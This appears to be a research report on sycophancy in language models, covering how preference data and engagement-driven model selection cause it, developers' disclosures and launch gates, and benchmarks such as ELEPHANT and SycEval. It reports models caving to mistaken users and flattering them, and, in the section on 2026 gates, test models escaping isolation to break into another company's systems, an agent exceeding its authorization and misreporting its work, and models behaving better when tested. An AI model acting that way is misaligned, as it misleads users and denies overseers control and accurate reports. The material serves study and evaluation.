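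Only 4% of the training examples had more than one turn, and none showed an assistant caving. When just one of two replies endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred only 10.6% of the time. But in about half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred reply, and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected reply. The large model caved 22.5 times as often as the small one. The model trained on this data seems to have learned to resemble the large model and differ from the small one, even in ways that no single pair of replies showed.

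To test this, Blank and colleagues trained on that part of the data alone. The model caved 35% of the time with the original labels and 0.6% of the time when the labels were reversed, so that the small model's replies counted as preferred. They then trained 15 models with different pairs of writers and compared each model's caving rate with ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the caving rates of the models that wrote the preferred and rejected replies. This quantity accounted for 76% of the variation among the 15 models. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples made little difference, because the signal was spread thinly through the whole set.

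The reversal is strong evidence of cause and effect, though only for small models answering multiple-choice questions. It may also explain why preference training slightly reduced caving in Tülu-3, whose developers had drawn replies from a pool of models instead of always preferring one writer's. When Blank and colleagues rewrote Tülu-3's pairs with the two Qwen models, caving more than doubled.

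*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* cautioned in 2023 that the effects of such training depend on the mix of prompts and the preference model. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), for example, choosing replies with a public reward model called Starling made feedback on poems less sycophantic, and choosing from more candidates reduced sycophancy further. Knowing that a company trains on preferences is therefore weak evidence on its own. The important evidence is how the company's reward scores a reply that agrees with a mistaken user compared with one that corrects the same user.

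### Judge instructions and user profiles

The problem remains when a model that follows written principles replaces human raters, because a principle can favor agreement without mentioning it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then used 20 such rubrics, and 20 opposite ones that played down the same values, to train a small Llama model.

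After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposite values. The difference went in the same direction for all 20 values and was still growing when training stopped. But it was modest, and the researchers had picked values they expected to cause trouble. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment shows how a well-meant rubric could make a model more sycophantic, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

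The largest effect in the study arose after training, from the remembered user profile that many assistants place in front of each new question. Across 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama, adding a one-paragraph profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points. Adding someone else's profile made little difference. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic, so these figures measure sensitivity to a profile, not how often assistants agree inappropriately in ordinary use. Still, a company could make its product more sycophantic by switching on a memory feature, without changing the training reward.

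### Which forms a reward disclosure can predict

The evidence supports different expectations for different forms of sycophancy.

| Form | Evidence on its source | What a disclosed change in the reward can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping an answer when the user objects | Preference training raised it in OLMo 3 and slightly lowered it in Tülu-3 | That the rate may change, and the direction if the disclosure describes the data in detail |
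| Deferring to a claim in the prompt | Present in every base model that Yao and colleagues tested | Perhaps its strength, but not whether it exists |
| Warmth and praise | Rewarding hearts made Meta's assistant more cheerful | A change in tone, but not whether the praise is deserved |
| Agreeing with a remembered user | A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models | Very little, since the profile arrives after training |

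None of these studies isolates the tendency to silently leave out criticism and tracks it through training. A reward based on user approval would plausibly encourage this tendency, since users seldom give a response a thumbs-down for omitting criticism they don't know about, but this is a guess.

A disclosure about the training reward is most useful for anticipating caving and excessive warmth, but even there it is a reason to test the next model rather than a forecast of its score. Learning that a developer has added users' clicks to the reward should raise one's estimate of both behaviors more than learning of their removal should lower it, because the example replies, the models that wrote the pairs and the judge's rubric can all still favor agreement after the clicks are gone.

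### What the companies have disclosed

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI did not disclose how much weight it gave the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, or explain what its main reward signal measured. Willison was surprised that OpenAI appeared not to have used the clicks as a reward before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Even an attentive outsider like him had not known whether they were already part of the reward.

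Meta has published more numbers, including the exact weights in an experiment by Han and colleagues, who also explain why they chose hearts. Meta was explicitly looking for a signal connected with retention. For each additional 10 percentage points in the share of replies people marked with a heart on their first day, their odds of using Meta AI in their second week were 8% higher. The paper describes a 2025 experiment, however, and doesn't establish what reward Meta AI uses today.

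Anthropic emphasizes written principles. In 2022 it described a method in which a model compares replies against such principles, and it now publishes a constitution that it uses to train Claude. It has also described training on synthetic data about relationship advice. The HH-RLHF data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined is also public, so outsiders could measure directly how much it favors agreement. But that data dates from 2022 and may have little in common with what Anthropic uses now.

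Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 mentions rewards from checkable answers and from models acting as judges. When xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, it wrote that it had used reasoning models as reward models to improve the assistant's style and personality, and had compared versions on live traffic. The rubric experiment showed that the instructions these judges follow matter more for sycophancy than the fact that they are models.

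Disclosures can also come much later than OpenAI's did. Meta's most detailed account of training for engagement appeared in March 2026 and covers models it had deployed between July 2024 and April 2025. By then, outsiders could use it only to interpret past behavior or anticipate the next version.

### Engagement without an engagement reward

A company can train for engagement even if its reward doesn't include engagement. It can produce several candidate models, give each to a random group of users, and release the one people return to most. It can then use that model to collect data for the next round of training.

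*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a process at Meta for the characters that users create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, not for the Meta AI assistant. The stated goal was to increase engagement, measured by how regularly people used the characters and how much they used them when they did. The main reward, though, came from trained annotators who compared replies. Meta used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or leave a thumbs-up only to help choose training examples.

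The annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and Meta also compared engagement in seven-day A/B trials of new models. The summary "we reward the preferences of trained annotators" would be accurate but misleading, because it omits both facts. Seven of the eight models deployed after launch increased engagement, the best by 8.8% on one measure and 19.4% on another. Engagement also influenced the choice of training algorithm, after a trial in which one method beat another by 1.5% on regularity of use.

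Nie and colleagues tracked many side effects, including false refusals, emoji and preachy tone, but not sycophancy. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, which could mean that the replies became more pleasant or more flattering. A developer following this process can notice when the reward has gone wrong, as Meta did with the twelfth version. According to a reward model trained on user traffic, that version beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but the amount of use fell by 2.9% in the live trial. Meta then began to treat win rates above 65% as a warning. This safeguard protects engagement from a faulty reward model but would not catch flattery that users enjoy.

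An invented example shows how much selection alone might increase flattery. Suppose a company trains eight candidate models with no approval in the reward. On average, they flatter users in 10% of relevant conversations, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The company releases the candidate with the highest user return rate. If that rate has a correlation of 0.5 with flattery, the chosen model will flatter users in about 12% of conversations on average. If each new group of eight varies in the same way around the last winner, the figure reaches about 21% after five rounds, even though the reward never changed. If users disliked flattery, the same process would reduce it.

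Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for individual replies. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies makes a trait more common if it is overrepresented among the top-scoring replies. This applies to whole models only by analogy, because a company compares far fewer models than replies and usually looks at more than one measure. But OpenAI's choice of HH for the April 2025 update seems to have been the same kind of selection, and removing the clicks from the reward would not have changed the company's preference for high return rates.

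Engagement can also influence which models are released. Han and colleagues used their heart-predicting reward model to score ten versions of Meta's model on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and found that the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with live reactions. They suggest using the reward model, together with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, to stop releases that would earn fewer hearts. A model might fail the hearts check because it had become less flattering.

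### What a useful disclosure would contain

A list of reward sources should also identify who or what produced each one. For human ratings, it should include whether the raters wrote the prompts and what they were asked to prefer. For a model judge, it should include the full rubric. For pairs of replies, it should name the models that wrote the preferred and rejected replies, because that detail exposed the problem in OLMo 3.

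The disclosure should also give the weight on each source and some measure of how hard the developer trained against the total reward. Changes since the last version are more informative than the absolute values, which outsiders have no good way to compare between companies. A developer that considers its exact weights a trade secret could still say that the weight on user approval had gone up. The disclosure should also cover changes to memory, the number of candidate models, and the measures used to choose between them. If daily use or retention was one of those measures, the disclosure should say so even if neither is part of the reward.

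Outsiders can't verify most of this, and a company loses little by publishing a flattering description. A result from the reward itself would be harder to misrepresent. The developer could repeat Shapira and colleagues' comparison of agreeing and correcting replies on its own reward model and report how often the agreeing reply scores higher. The result would be a leading indicator if the developer ran the comparison before training began. An outside group should choose the prompts and keep them private, because a developer that knew them could train its reward model to favor correction only on those prompts.

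## Whether a sycophancy test can stop a launch

The release decision is a developer's last chance to keep a sycophantic model from users. A sycophancy test can be part of that decision as a tracking test, which staff use to compare versions but can launch in spite of, or as a launch-blocking evaluation, which a model must pass to be released. Both kinds can use the same prompts and judge model, so outsiders can't tell which one produced a published score unless they also know whether a failing score blocks the launch.

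According to OpenAI's May 2 account, the tests that could block a launch in April 2025 mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (stating invented things as fact) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches. It did not yet track sycophancy this way. Its research on mirroring and emotional reliance was under way but was not part of the deployment process.

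OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much freedom a tracking test leaves a developer. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning revealed less of its misbehavior than the previous model's had. It released Astra anyway in September 2026, because other tests suggested that the model misbehaved less often. OpenAI said it would not accept further decline "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to demonstrate alignment, but didn't say what the limit was.

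### OpenAI's promise and its record since

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behavior issues, such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as formal grounds for blocking a launch. It would act on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, testers' unease about the April update could have outweighed users' approval. OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch.

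In its promise, OpenAI didn't set a passing score or name the person who would give the approval. Some vagueness was unavoidable, since nobody can put a number on an experienced tester's sense that something is off. But the vagueness also makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI has broken the promise, because the company can always conclude that the signals were good enough on balance.

GPT-5 was the first big test of the promise, in August 2025. OpenAI measured its sycophancy before the launch and reported a large improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 would have passed almost any sensible threshold, so the launch doesn't show whether a bad score would have stopped it. For an October update to GPT-5, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental-health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* describes the new test sets that OpenAI created for this work.

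Sycophancy is harder to find in the 2026 system cards for ChatGPT's default models. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, includes disallowed content, mental health, hallucinations and bias, but not sycophancy. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August, also omits it. Both cards report on emotional reliance, a related but different problem. An assistant can encourage a lonely user to call a friend and still praise that user's bad business plan. OpenAI may test these models for sycophancy privately, but a rule that blocks launches is much harder to check when OpenAI doesn't publish the result.

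The same two cards show that OpenAI released both models even though other safety scores fell. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than its predecessor at avoiding disallowed gore and sexual content, and the difference was statistically significant. OpenAI released it with an extra filter for sexual content, and an update later in May raised both scores. In August, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages that complied with policy in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, also a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released that model too, noting that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on real users.

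This resembles April 2025, when a good result from live users outweighed a warning from inside the company. In the August 2026 live trial, though, OpenAI looked for harmful replies as well as signs that users liked the model. The decision may well have been reasonable, but if a significant decline on a self-harm test doesn't automatically stop a launch, a similar decline on a sycophancy test probably wouldn't either.

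### The new gates of 2026

OpenAI adopted its strictest release rules after a security failure. In July 2026, models it was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then required Astra to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. It also paused internal work that didn't meet the new safeguards.

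The alignment tests in the Astra card examine whether the model works around a denied request, misreports what it has done, damages data in workplace software, or obeys improper instructions from other agents. None of them measures whether it agrees with a mistaken user. The closest test is a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", from the tests of whether a monitor can tell what influenced an answer. The added material, presumably a patient's view, shifted Astra's answers, though the justification in its reasoning often looked independent of that material. That sounds a lot like sycophancy, but OpenAI scored how visible the influence was, not whether Astra should have resisted it.

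OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a board committee oversees them. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the main concerns during internal use are bypassed security restrictions, leaked data and sensitive information sent to unauthorized destinations. The reviews are general enough to cover sycophancy, but OpenAI designed them mainly around agents that take unauthorized actions.

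Under these rules, OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on staying within its authorization and on how it told users about the work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The second fault is at least close to sycophancy, because an agent that overstates its work is telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI had also slowed the release of the original Astra in August, but because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

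The GPT-6.1 decision is good evidence that a model's behavior can now stop a launch at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that sycophancy can. After the Hugging Face break-in, releasing another agent that exceeded its authority would have been very embarrassing. A chat model that flatters people a little more than the last one would cause less alarm and might do better in A/B tests.

### What other developers have committed to

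Many companies have published rules for when they would hold back a dangerous model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares a dozen of these policies, including Meta's and xAI's, and finds that they commonly include conditions for halting deployment. The conditions apply to capabilities that could cause severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and also treats them as plans for managing catastrophic risks.

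Sycophancy fits poorly into such plans. OpenAI revised its own framework on April 15, 2025, nine days before it began rolling out the GPT-4o update. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) gives priority only to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The harm from sycophancy usually builds up over many conversations, so sycophancy would probably fail the last condition. OpenAI decided to track biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement capabilities, and removed persuasion from the framework.

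Sycophancy's absence from these frameworks is weak evidence of whether Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI would delay a model over it, because a company can still test for it under another policy. The frameworks do show that companies know how to write rules that can block a model, and that such rules can be withdrawn. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of models that outgrew its ability to control them, but rolled this back in February 2026, Axios reports. The withdrawal of a sycophancy rule would be a useful leading indicator, because it would come before the launch that the rule might have stopped.

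### The attorneys general's letter

US state officials have asked for much more specific commitments on sycophancy. On December 9, 2025, a bipartisan group of Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The group had 42 members, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

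Several of the letter's 16 demands concern the decision to launch. The attorneys general want companies to test for harmful sycophancy before offering a model to the public, and to commit to publishing the results before rollout. They also want companies to name the executives responsible, keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions, and recall a product if they can't stem dangerous outputs. They want outside researchers to be able to test models before release and publish their findings without the company's permission. They asked for confirmation by January 16, 2026.

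The letter's central demand is for "reasonable and appropriate" tests, but it sets no limit on sycophancy. It isn't a law itself and relies on existing laws on defective products, unfair or deceptive practices, and the protection of children. For example, the attorneys general cite a Maryland law that requires companies to assess how online products affect children. They suggest that companies may already be breaking such laws by letting these outputs become widespread.

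They also cite OpenAI's May 2025 account as evidence that training on thumbs-up clicks can cause sycophancy. That account was the most detailed explanation any company had given of such a failure. Its use in a legal warning gives developers a reason to fix the problem, but also to disclose less about future failures.

Florida, which had signed the letter, sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). In October, eight more states sued, alleging that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that reinforce dangerous beliefs. At least four of the eight had also signed the letter: Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia. The eight states want courts to order changes in how ChatGPT operates, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).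 None of the allegations has been proved in court, but such an order could define a testing duty more precisely than the letter does.

Laws on advanced AI may address sycophancy less directly. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. The framework covers "harmful manipulation", which only partly overlaps with sycophancy. A manipulative assistant tries to change what a user believes, while a sycophantic one usually leaves the user's belief alone or strengthens it, so a developer could test carefully for manipulation and still miss most sycophancy.

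### Grading the commitments

A company's commitment to block a launch is easier to trust if it names the test, sets the threshold in advance and identifies who decides. The company's record also matters, specifically whether it publishes failures and whether it has ever delayed a launch. The table grades three of OpenAI's commitments and, for comparison, what the attorneys general asked for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* names the decision-makers in the third row.

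| Commitment | Named test | Threshold set in advance | Named decision-maker | Published failures | Delayed launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 promise, as applied to sycophancy | Partly: reported for GPT-5, but not listed in two 2026 default-model cards | None in the promise | None in the promise | GPT-5's published result was an improvement | GPT-6.1 Astra, but over other behavior |
| Alignment gates and stage reviews of 2026 | Tests described, but not which ones block | None in the description of the gates | Partly: an advisory group may review and a board committee oversees | Yes, in general terms, for GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
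| Preparedness Framework, which doesn't track sycophancy | Yes, for three kinds of capability | Yes, "High" and "Critical" levels | Yes: leadership decides on the advisory group's recommendation | Partly: cards report the levels models reach | GPT-6 Astra, over hacking ability |
| Attorneys general's demands | A type of test only | No | Yes, named executives | Yes, results before rollout | Recall after release |

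A delay over sycophancy would be far more convincing than the other four points, because it would hurt the company the most. But delays are rare even for a company with a strict rule, because most models should pass. For an ordinary launch, the most useful evidence is a threshold the company published before it had the result.

### How a company can keep a commitment in form only

A company that sets its threshold after seeing the result can pass almost any model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% on the self-harm test, clearly below the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant (96.7%) but above the May version (85.2%). A rule of "no worse than the last model" would have blocked the launch, while "no worse than the model of three months ago" would have allowed it.

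A company that blocks a launch only for statistically significant declines can also make its rule more lenient by running a smaller test. In May, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant's compliance on emotional reliance had fallen from 99.5% to 96.3%, and that the change was not significant. The share of messages that broke policy had still risen about sevenfold, from 0.5% to 3.7%. The rise could have been chance, but a test with few conversations will often miss a real change. If an update doubled the rate of sycophantic replies from 5% to 10%, a comparison with 200 independent prompts per model would find a significant difference only about half the time, while one with 1,000 would find it about 99% of the time.

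Replacing the test has much the same effect. In the May card, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 92.4% on simulated self-harm conversations, slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 Instant's 91.3%. In the August card, the same two models scored 81.6% and 83.9%, reversing their order. OpenAI warns against comparing cards directly because graders, data and policies change, and there are good reasons to change them. But under a fixed 90% threshold, GPT-5.3 Instant would have passed in May and failed in August.

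A company with several tests can also choose the one that makes its new model look best. If the new model is no better than the old one, each test has roughly an even chance of showing some improvement. With five independent tests, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. A company can avoid suspicion by naming beforehand the test that will decide the launch and, when it introduces a new test, running both the old and new tests on both models.

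Exceptions for small updates may be the most serious loophole. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI said no launch is really small. It updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026 before replacing it in August, so a test required only for new model names would not have covered either update. Nor would it cover a new system prompt or memory feature.

### The case for private tests

Developers can reasonably reply that a company may already run blocking tests for sycophancy without announcing them, and may retrain a model that fails without telling outsiders. Publishing the test would also encourage developers to train models to pass it.

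A company's silence about whether it has a sycophancy test that can block a launch is weaker evidence against it if companies rarely publish such tests. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has one. If half of the companies with such a test would publish it, silence lowers the probability to 33%. If only one in ten would, silence lowers it to just 47%. The second case may be closer to the truth, because secrecy is common in this industry.

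The worry about training to the test applies mainly to the prompts. A company could keep those private and still publish the threshold, the number of prompts, the decision-maker and the result. It could also write new tests after training, as OpenAI did for some of its Astra evaluations, and describe them once the results are in. But constantly changing the tests makes it harder to compare models over time.

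Private prompts don't help if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers track this and set blocking thresholds for it. OpenAI's guidelines covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but not deployment.

Outside assessors could check a private rule without exposing the test. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four organizations access to internal models and data, and one of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in the company's alignment evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under the terms for another, Apollo Research, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. The blogger thezvi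 quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and welcomes the program, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged. Still, an assessor with this access could report whether a sycophancy test can block a launch, when OpenAI set the threshold, and whether any model has failed.

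## Independent benchmarks compared across model releases

Anyone who can send messages to a model can test it for sycophancy, whether or not its developer cooperates. A benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies, lets outsiders compare many models on the same questions. Scores usually come out after a model launches, but early enough to affect the next version. If researchers ran the same good benchmark on every major release, the scores would show fairly directly whether assistants were becoming more or less sycophantic.

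### Fifty-four models by release date

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) includes a comparison of this kind, made as part of an experiment on how AI advice changes people's choices. Participants faced 30 kinds of decision, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. Each person said which way they were leaning and then discussed the decision with a chatbot, starting from a standard message that described the choice and the leaning. To see whether their chatbot was typical, the researchers sent all 60 standard messages (one for each of two leanings per decision) to 54 other models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI.

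Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged each reply by counting the considerations that supported the user's leaning and those that opposed it. For example, if a user was inclined to sign up for more paid counting tasks, the extra money was a supporting consideration and the boredom an opposing one. A model's score is the average share of considerations that supported the user's leaning.

Testing prompts with both leanings keeps the score from depending on which option is better. Suppose a model gives every user the same four arguments, three for saving and one for investing. Then 75% of its arguments support a user who leans toward saving and 25% support one who leans toward investing, for an average of 50%. A score above 50% means the arguments change with the user.

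All 54 models leaned toward the user. The first few did so somewhat less than later ones, but the rise since 2024 has been small and not statistically significant (p = 0.136). The judge also rated each reply for agreement with the user and for flattery, and neither rating showed a significant trend. For comparison, the researchers told one version of their own chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning. It was more sycophantic than all 54 models, and at the estimated pace the models would take 10.1 years to reach its level.

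### How much weight the flat trend can bear

The result is better evidence against a large change than against a small one. A p-value of 0.136 implies a 95% confidence interval that runs from a slight decline to a rise about 2.3 times as fast as the estimate. At the fastest rate in that interval, models would match the confidence-boosting chatbot in four or five years instead of ten. The interval is also evidence against a substantial fall across the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic both report that their newer models flatter less, and they could still be right, because the trend counts each model equally, however many people use it. A big improvement in one company's latest assistant would therefore barely affect the trend.

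The test conditions were also unusual, because a short system prompt told each model that it was a chatbot having a friendly conversation and should usually reply in about two sentences. Commercial assistants follow their own companies' instructions and often write several paragraphs, which leaves room for more praise and more objections. Conlon and Schwardmann did score replies from ChatGPT itself and found a level similar to their own chatbot's. But they tested the 54 models through APIs, the interfaces programmers use, so the trend applies to models rather than finished products.

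They scored only each model's first reply. In the main experiment, the ordinary chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration in its first reply if that consideration favored the user's leaning, and 29 points more likely over a whole conversation. For the confidence-boosting version, the gap was 66 points in the first reply and 59 over the conversation. First replies therefore made the ordinary chatbot look less sycophantic than it was and the confidence-boosting version look more sycophantic. A trend based on them would also miss a new model that starts out balanced and gives in to the user later. This seems to be common. In *FIGS*, a benchmark of longer conversations, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) found that 94% of the failures their judge cited came after the first reply.

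Using Claude to judge every model at least keeps the standard constant. To check its ratings, four research assistants rated 160 conversations from the experiment. Claude's ratings matched theirs on 79% of the considerations, while their ratings matched one another's on 73%. That is reassuring for a task so open to interpretation, but those conversations involved only GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so the check doesn't show that Claude rates the other 54 models, including those from its own developer, equally well.

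The scores are also less reliable because the judge found no considerations of either kind in 24.4% of the replies. The researchers gave those replies a value of 50%, which pulls every model's score toward neutral. For example, a model that supports the user 70% of the time when it offers considerations scores 67% if 15% of its replies contain none, but 63% if 35% do. The trend could therefore look flatter than it is if newer models more often answer with a question or a pleasantry. A reply without considerations can also be pure flattery ("Trust your instincts!"). The separate flattery ratings should detect some of this, so it is useful to know that they show no trend.

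Finally, most of the 30 decisions come from economics, and Conlon and Schwardmann note that sycophancy may matter more where a person's identity or ego is involved. The flat line is therefore weak evidence about whether newer assistants are more likely to praise a bad poem or take the user's side in a family quarrel.

### Benchmarks for personal advice

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests these more personal situations. It measures four ways a reply can protect the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. The reply can validate the user's feelings or perspective, avoid giving clear guidance, accept a doubtful premise, or take the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

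For the first three, a model's score is usually its rate of sycophantic replies minus the rate among people who answered the same prompts. On 3,027 requests for advice, 11 models validated the user 72% of the time and people did so 22% of the time, giving an average validation score of 50 points. The models avoided direct guidance in 84% of cases, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. The human baseline makes the 88% rate less alarming, because people also accept the framing of most such questions.

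To measure the fourth form, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts from "Am I the Asshole" whose writers the forum had cleared of blame. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. A model with consistent standards should not clear both people, but on average the models cleared both 48% of the time. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 68% for a small Llama model. The test doesn't require a model to share the forum's morals, since a model could disagree with the forum every time and still never clear both people.

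A related study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), measured only how often 11 models explicitly endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. *Science* published it in spring 2026, according to United Nations University's *the echo chamber in your pocket*. In the October 2025 preprint, the models endorsed users' actions 47% more often than people did on general advice questions. They also cleared the user in 51% of cases where the forum had found the user at fault, and endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone.

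That endorsement rate leaves out replies that neither clearly endorse the action nor clearly decline to. For a typical model, this left only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful actions. The main findings held when the researchers also counted implicit approval, but the exclusions would make it harder to track change. If a new model replaced "you did the right thing" with vague sympathy, many of its replies would drop out of the calculation, and its score could fall even if users felt just as reassured.

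The two studies share five authors, and both use 3,027 advice questions and 2,000 forum posts whose writers the forum's members had judged to be at fault. Both find that models affirm users far more than people do, but because the studies overlap so much, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than two.

### Benchmarks with a right answer

SycEval, a benchmark that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a model abandons its answer under pressure. As Pulipaka and colleagues describe it, the model first answers a mathematical or medical question. A challenger then objects in four increasingly forceful ways: a simple contradiction, a claim of expertise, a justification and an invented citation. A grader compares the model's answers before and after each objection with a reference answer.

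SycEval counts any change between a right and a wrong answer after a challenge as sycophancy, even when the model corrects a mistake. It reports those corrections separately as "progressive" sycophancy, but they still raise the overall rate. The overall rate is therefore a poor measure of change over time, because a more accurate model has fewer mistakes to correct. Its rate could fall even if it abandons correct answers just as readily.

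SYCON Bench, which tests whether models keep their position through five rounds of disagreement, can also count a justified change of mind as sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues applied its scoring to 55 conversations in which the user supplied good new evidence and the model should have changed its mind. The scoring recorded a reversal in 25 of them.

BrokenMath, another benchmark from 2025, gives models competition-level theorems that have been altered to be false and checks whether the models "prove" them anyway. One advantage is that the sycophantic answer is wrong, not a matter of taste. But models that are better at math will notice more of the false theorems, so part of any improvement would come from mathematical ability rather than reduced sycophancy.

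### Why Gemini ranks both first and last

Ye and colleagues point out that SycEval ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT ranks it as the least. GPT-4o's rankings are roughly the reverse.

The results differ mainly because the two benchmarks put models under different kinds of pressure. In SycEval, someone insists that a factual answer is wrong. In ELEPHANT, the user describes a situation without contradicting the model, and the benchmark measures whether the reply is more comforting or less direct than a person's would be. A model can be blunt about a user's behavior and still abandon correct algebra when challenged. SycEval's scoring may add to the difference, since a model that makes many mistakes and accepts correction gets a higher overall sycophancy rate.

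Gemini's good result in ELEPHANT also depends heavily on one set of prompts, the posts whose writers the forum had found at fault. On these, Gemini validated the writer about as often as people did and accepted the writer's framing 21 points less often. On general advice, its validation score was 52 points, slightly worse than the average for all 11 models.

Other models show similar reversals. Cheng and colleagues note that a small Llama model had twice the factual sycophancy rate of a large one in earlier research, but the two score about the same on ELEPHANT. These results make it hard to defend a single ranking of models by sycophancy, or a single trend over time. If a company's newer models keep their answers more often when users push back but also comfort users more, one benchmark will show progress while another shows decline.

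Syco-bench has this problem with just four tests. They measure whether a model sides with the user over a friend, shifts its position toward the user's, favors an idea more when the user takes credit for it, and plays along with delusional statements. Models differ a lot on each test, but a model's score on one generally only weakly predicts its score on another. The benchmark's creators suggest that the tests may capture fairly independent aspects of sycophancy, or that some may not measure it well.

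The first explanation seems plausible because the remedies differ. A developer worried about lawsuits could train a model to challenge delusions without addressing its tendency to prefer the user's ideas. But noise could also weaken the correlations. If two tests measure traits with a true correlation of 0.6, and half of the variation in each test's scores is random error, the expected correlation between the scores is only 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.3. Running each test several times on every model would show how much of the weakness comes from noise.

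### Successive releases from the same company

Comparing a company's models with their predecessors avoids some of the problems with rankings. ELEPHANT includes one such pair, GPT-4o and GPT-5. The GPT-4o version dates from November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The table gives the main scores as percentage points above the baseline. The last row instead gives the percentage of conflicts in which the model told both sides they were not at fault.

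| What the benchmark measured | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation, general advice | 56 | 44 |
| Avoiding clear guidance, general advice | 78 | 32 |
| Accepting the framing, general advice | 34 | 22 |
| Validation, user at fault | 76 | 45 |
| Avoiding clear guidance, user at fault | 87 | 25 |
| Accepting the framing, user at fault | 34 | 41 |
| Accepting unsupported assumptions | 34 | 45 |
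| Clearing both sides of a conflict | 40 | 22 |

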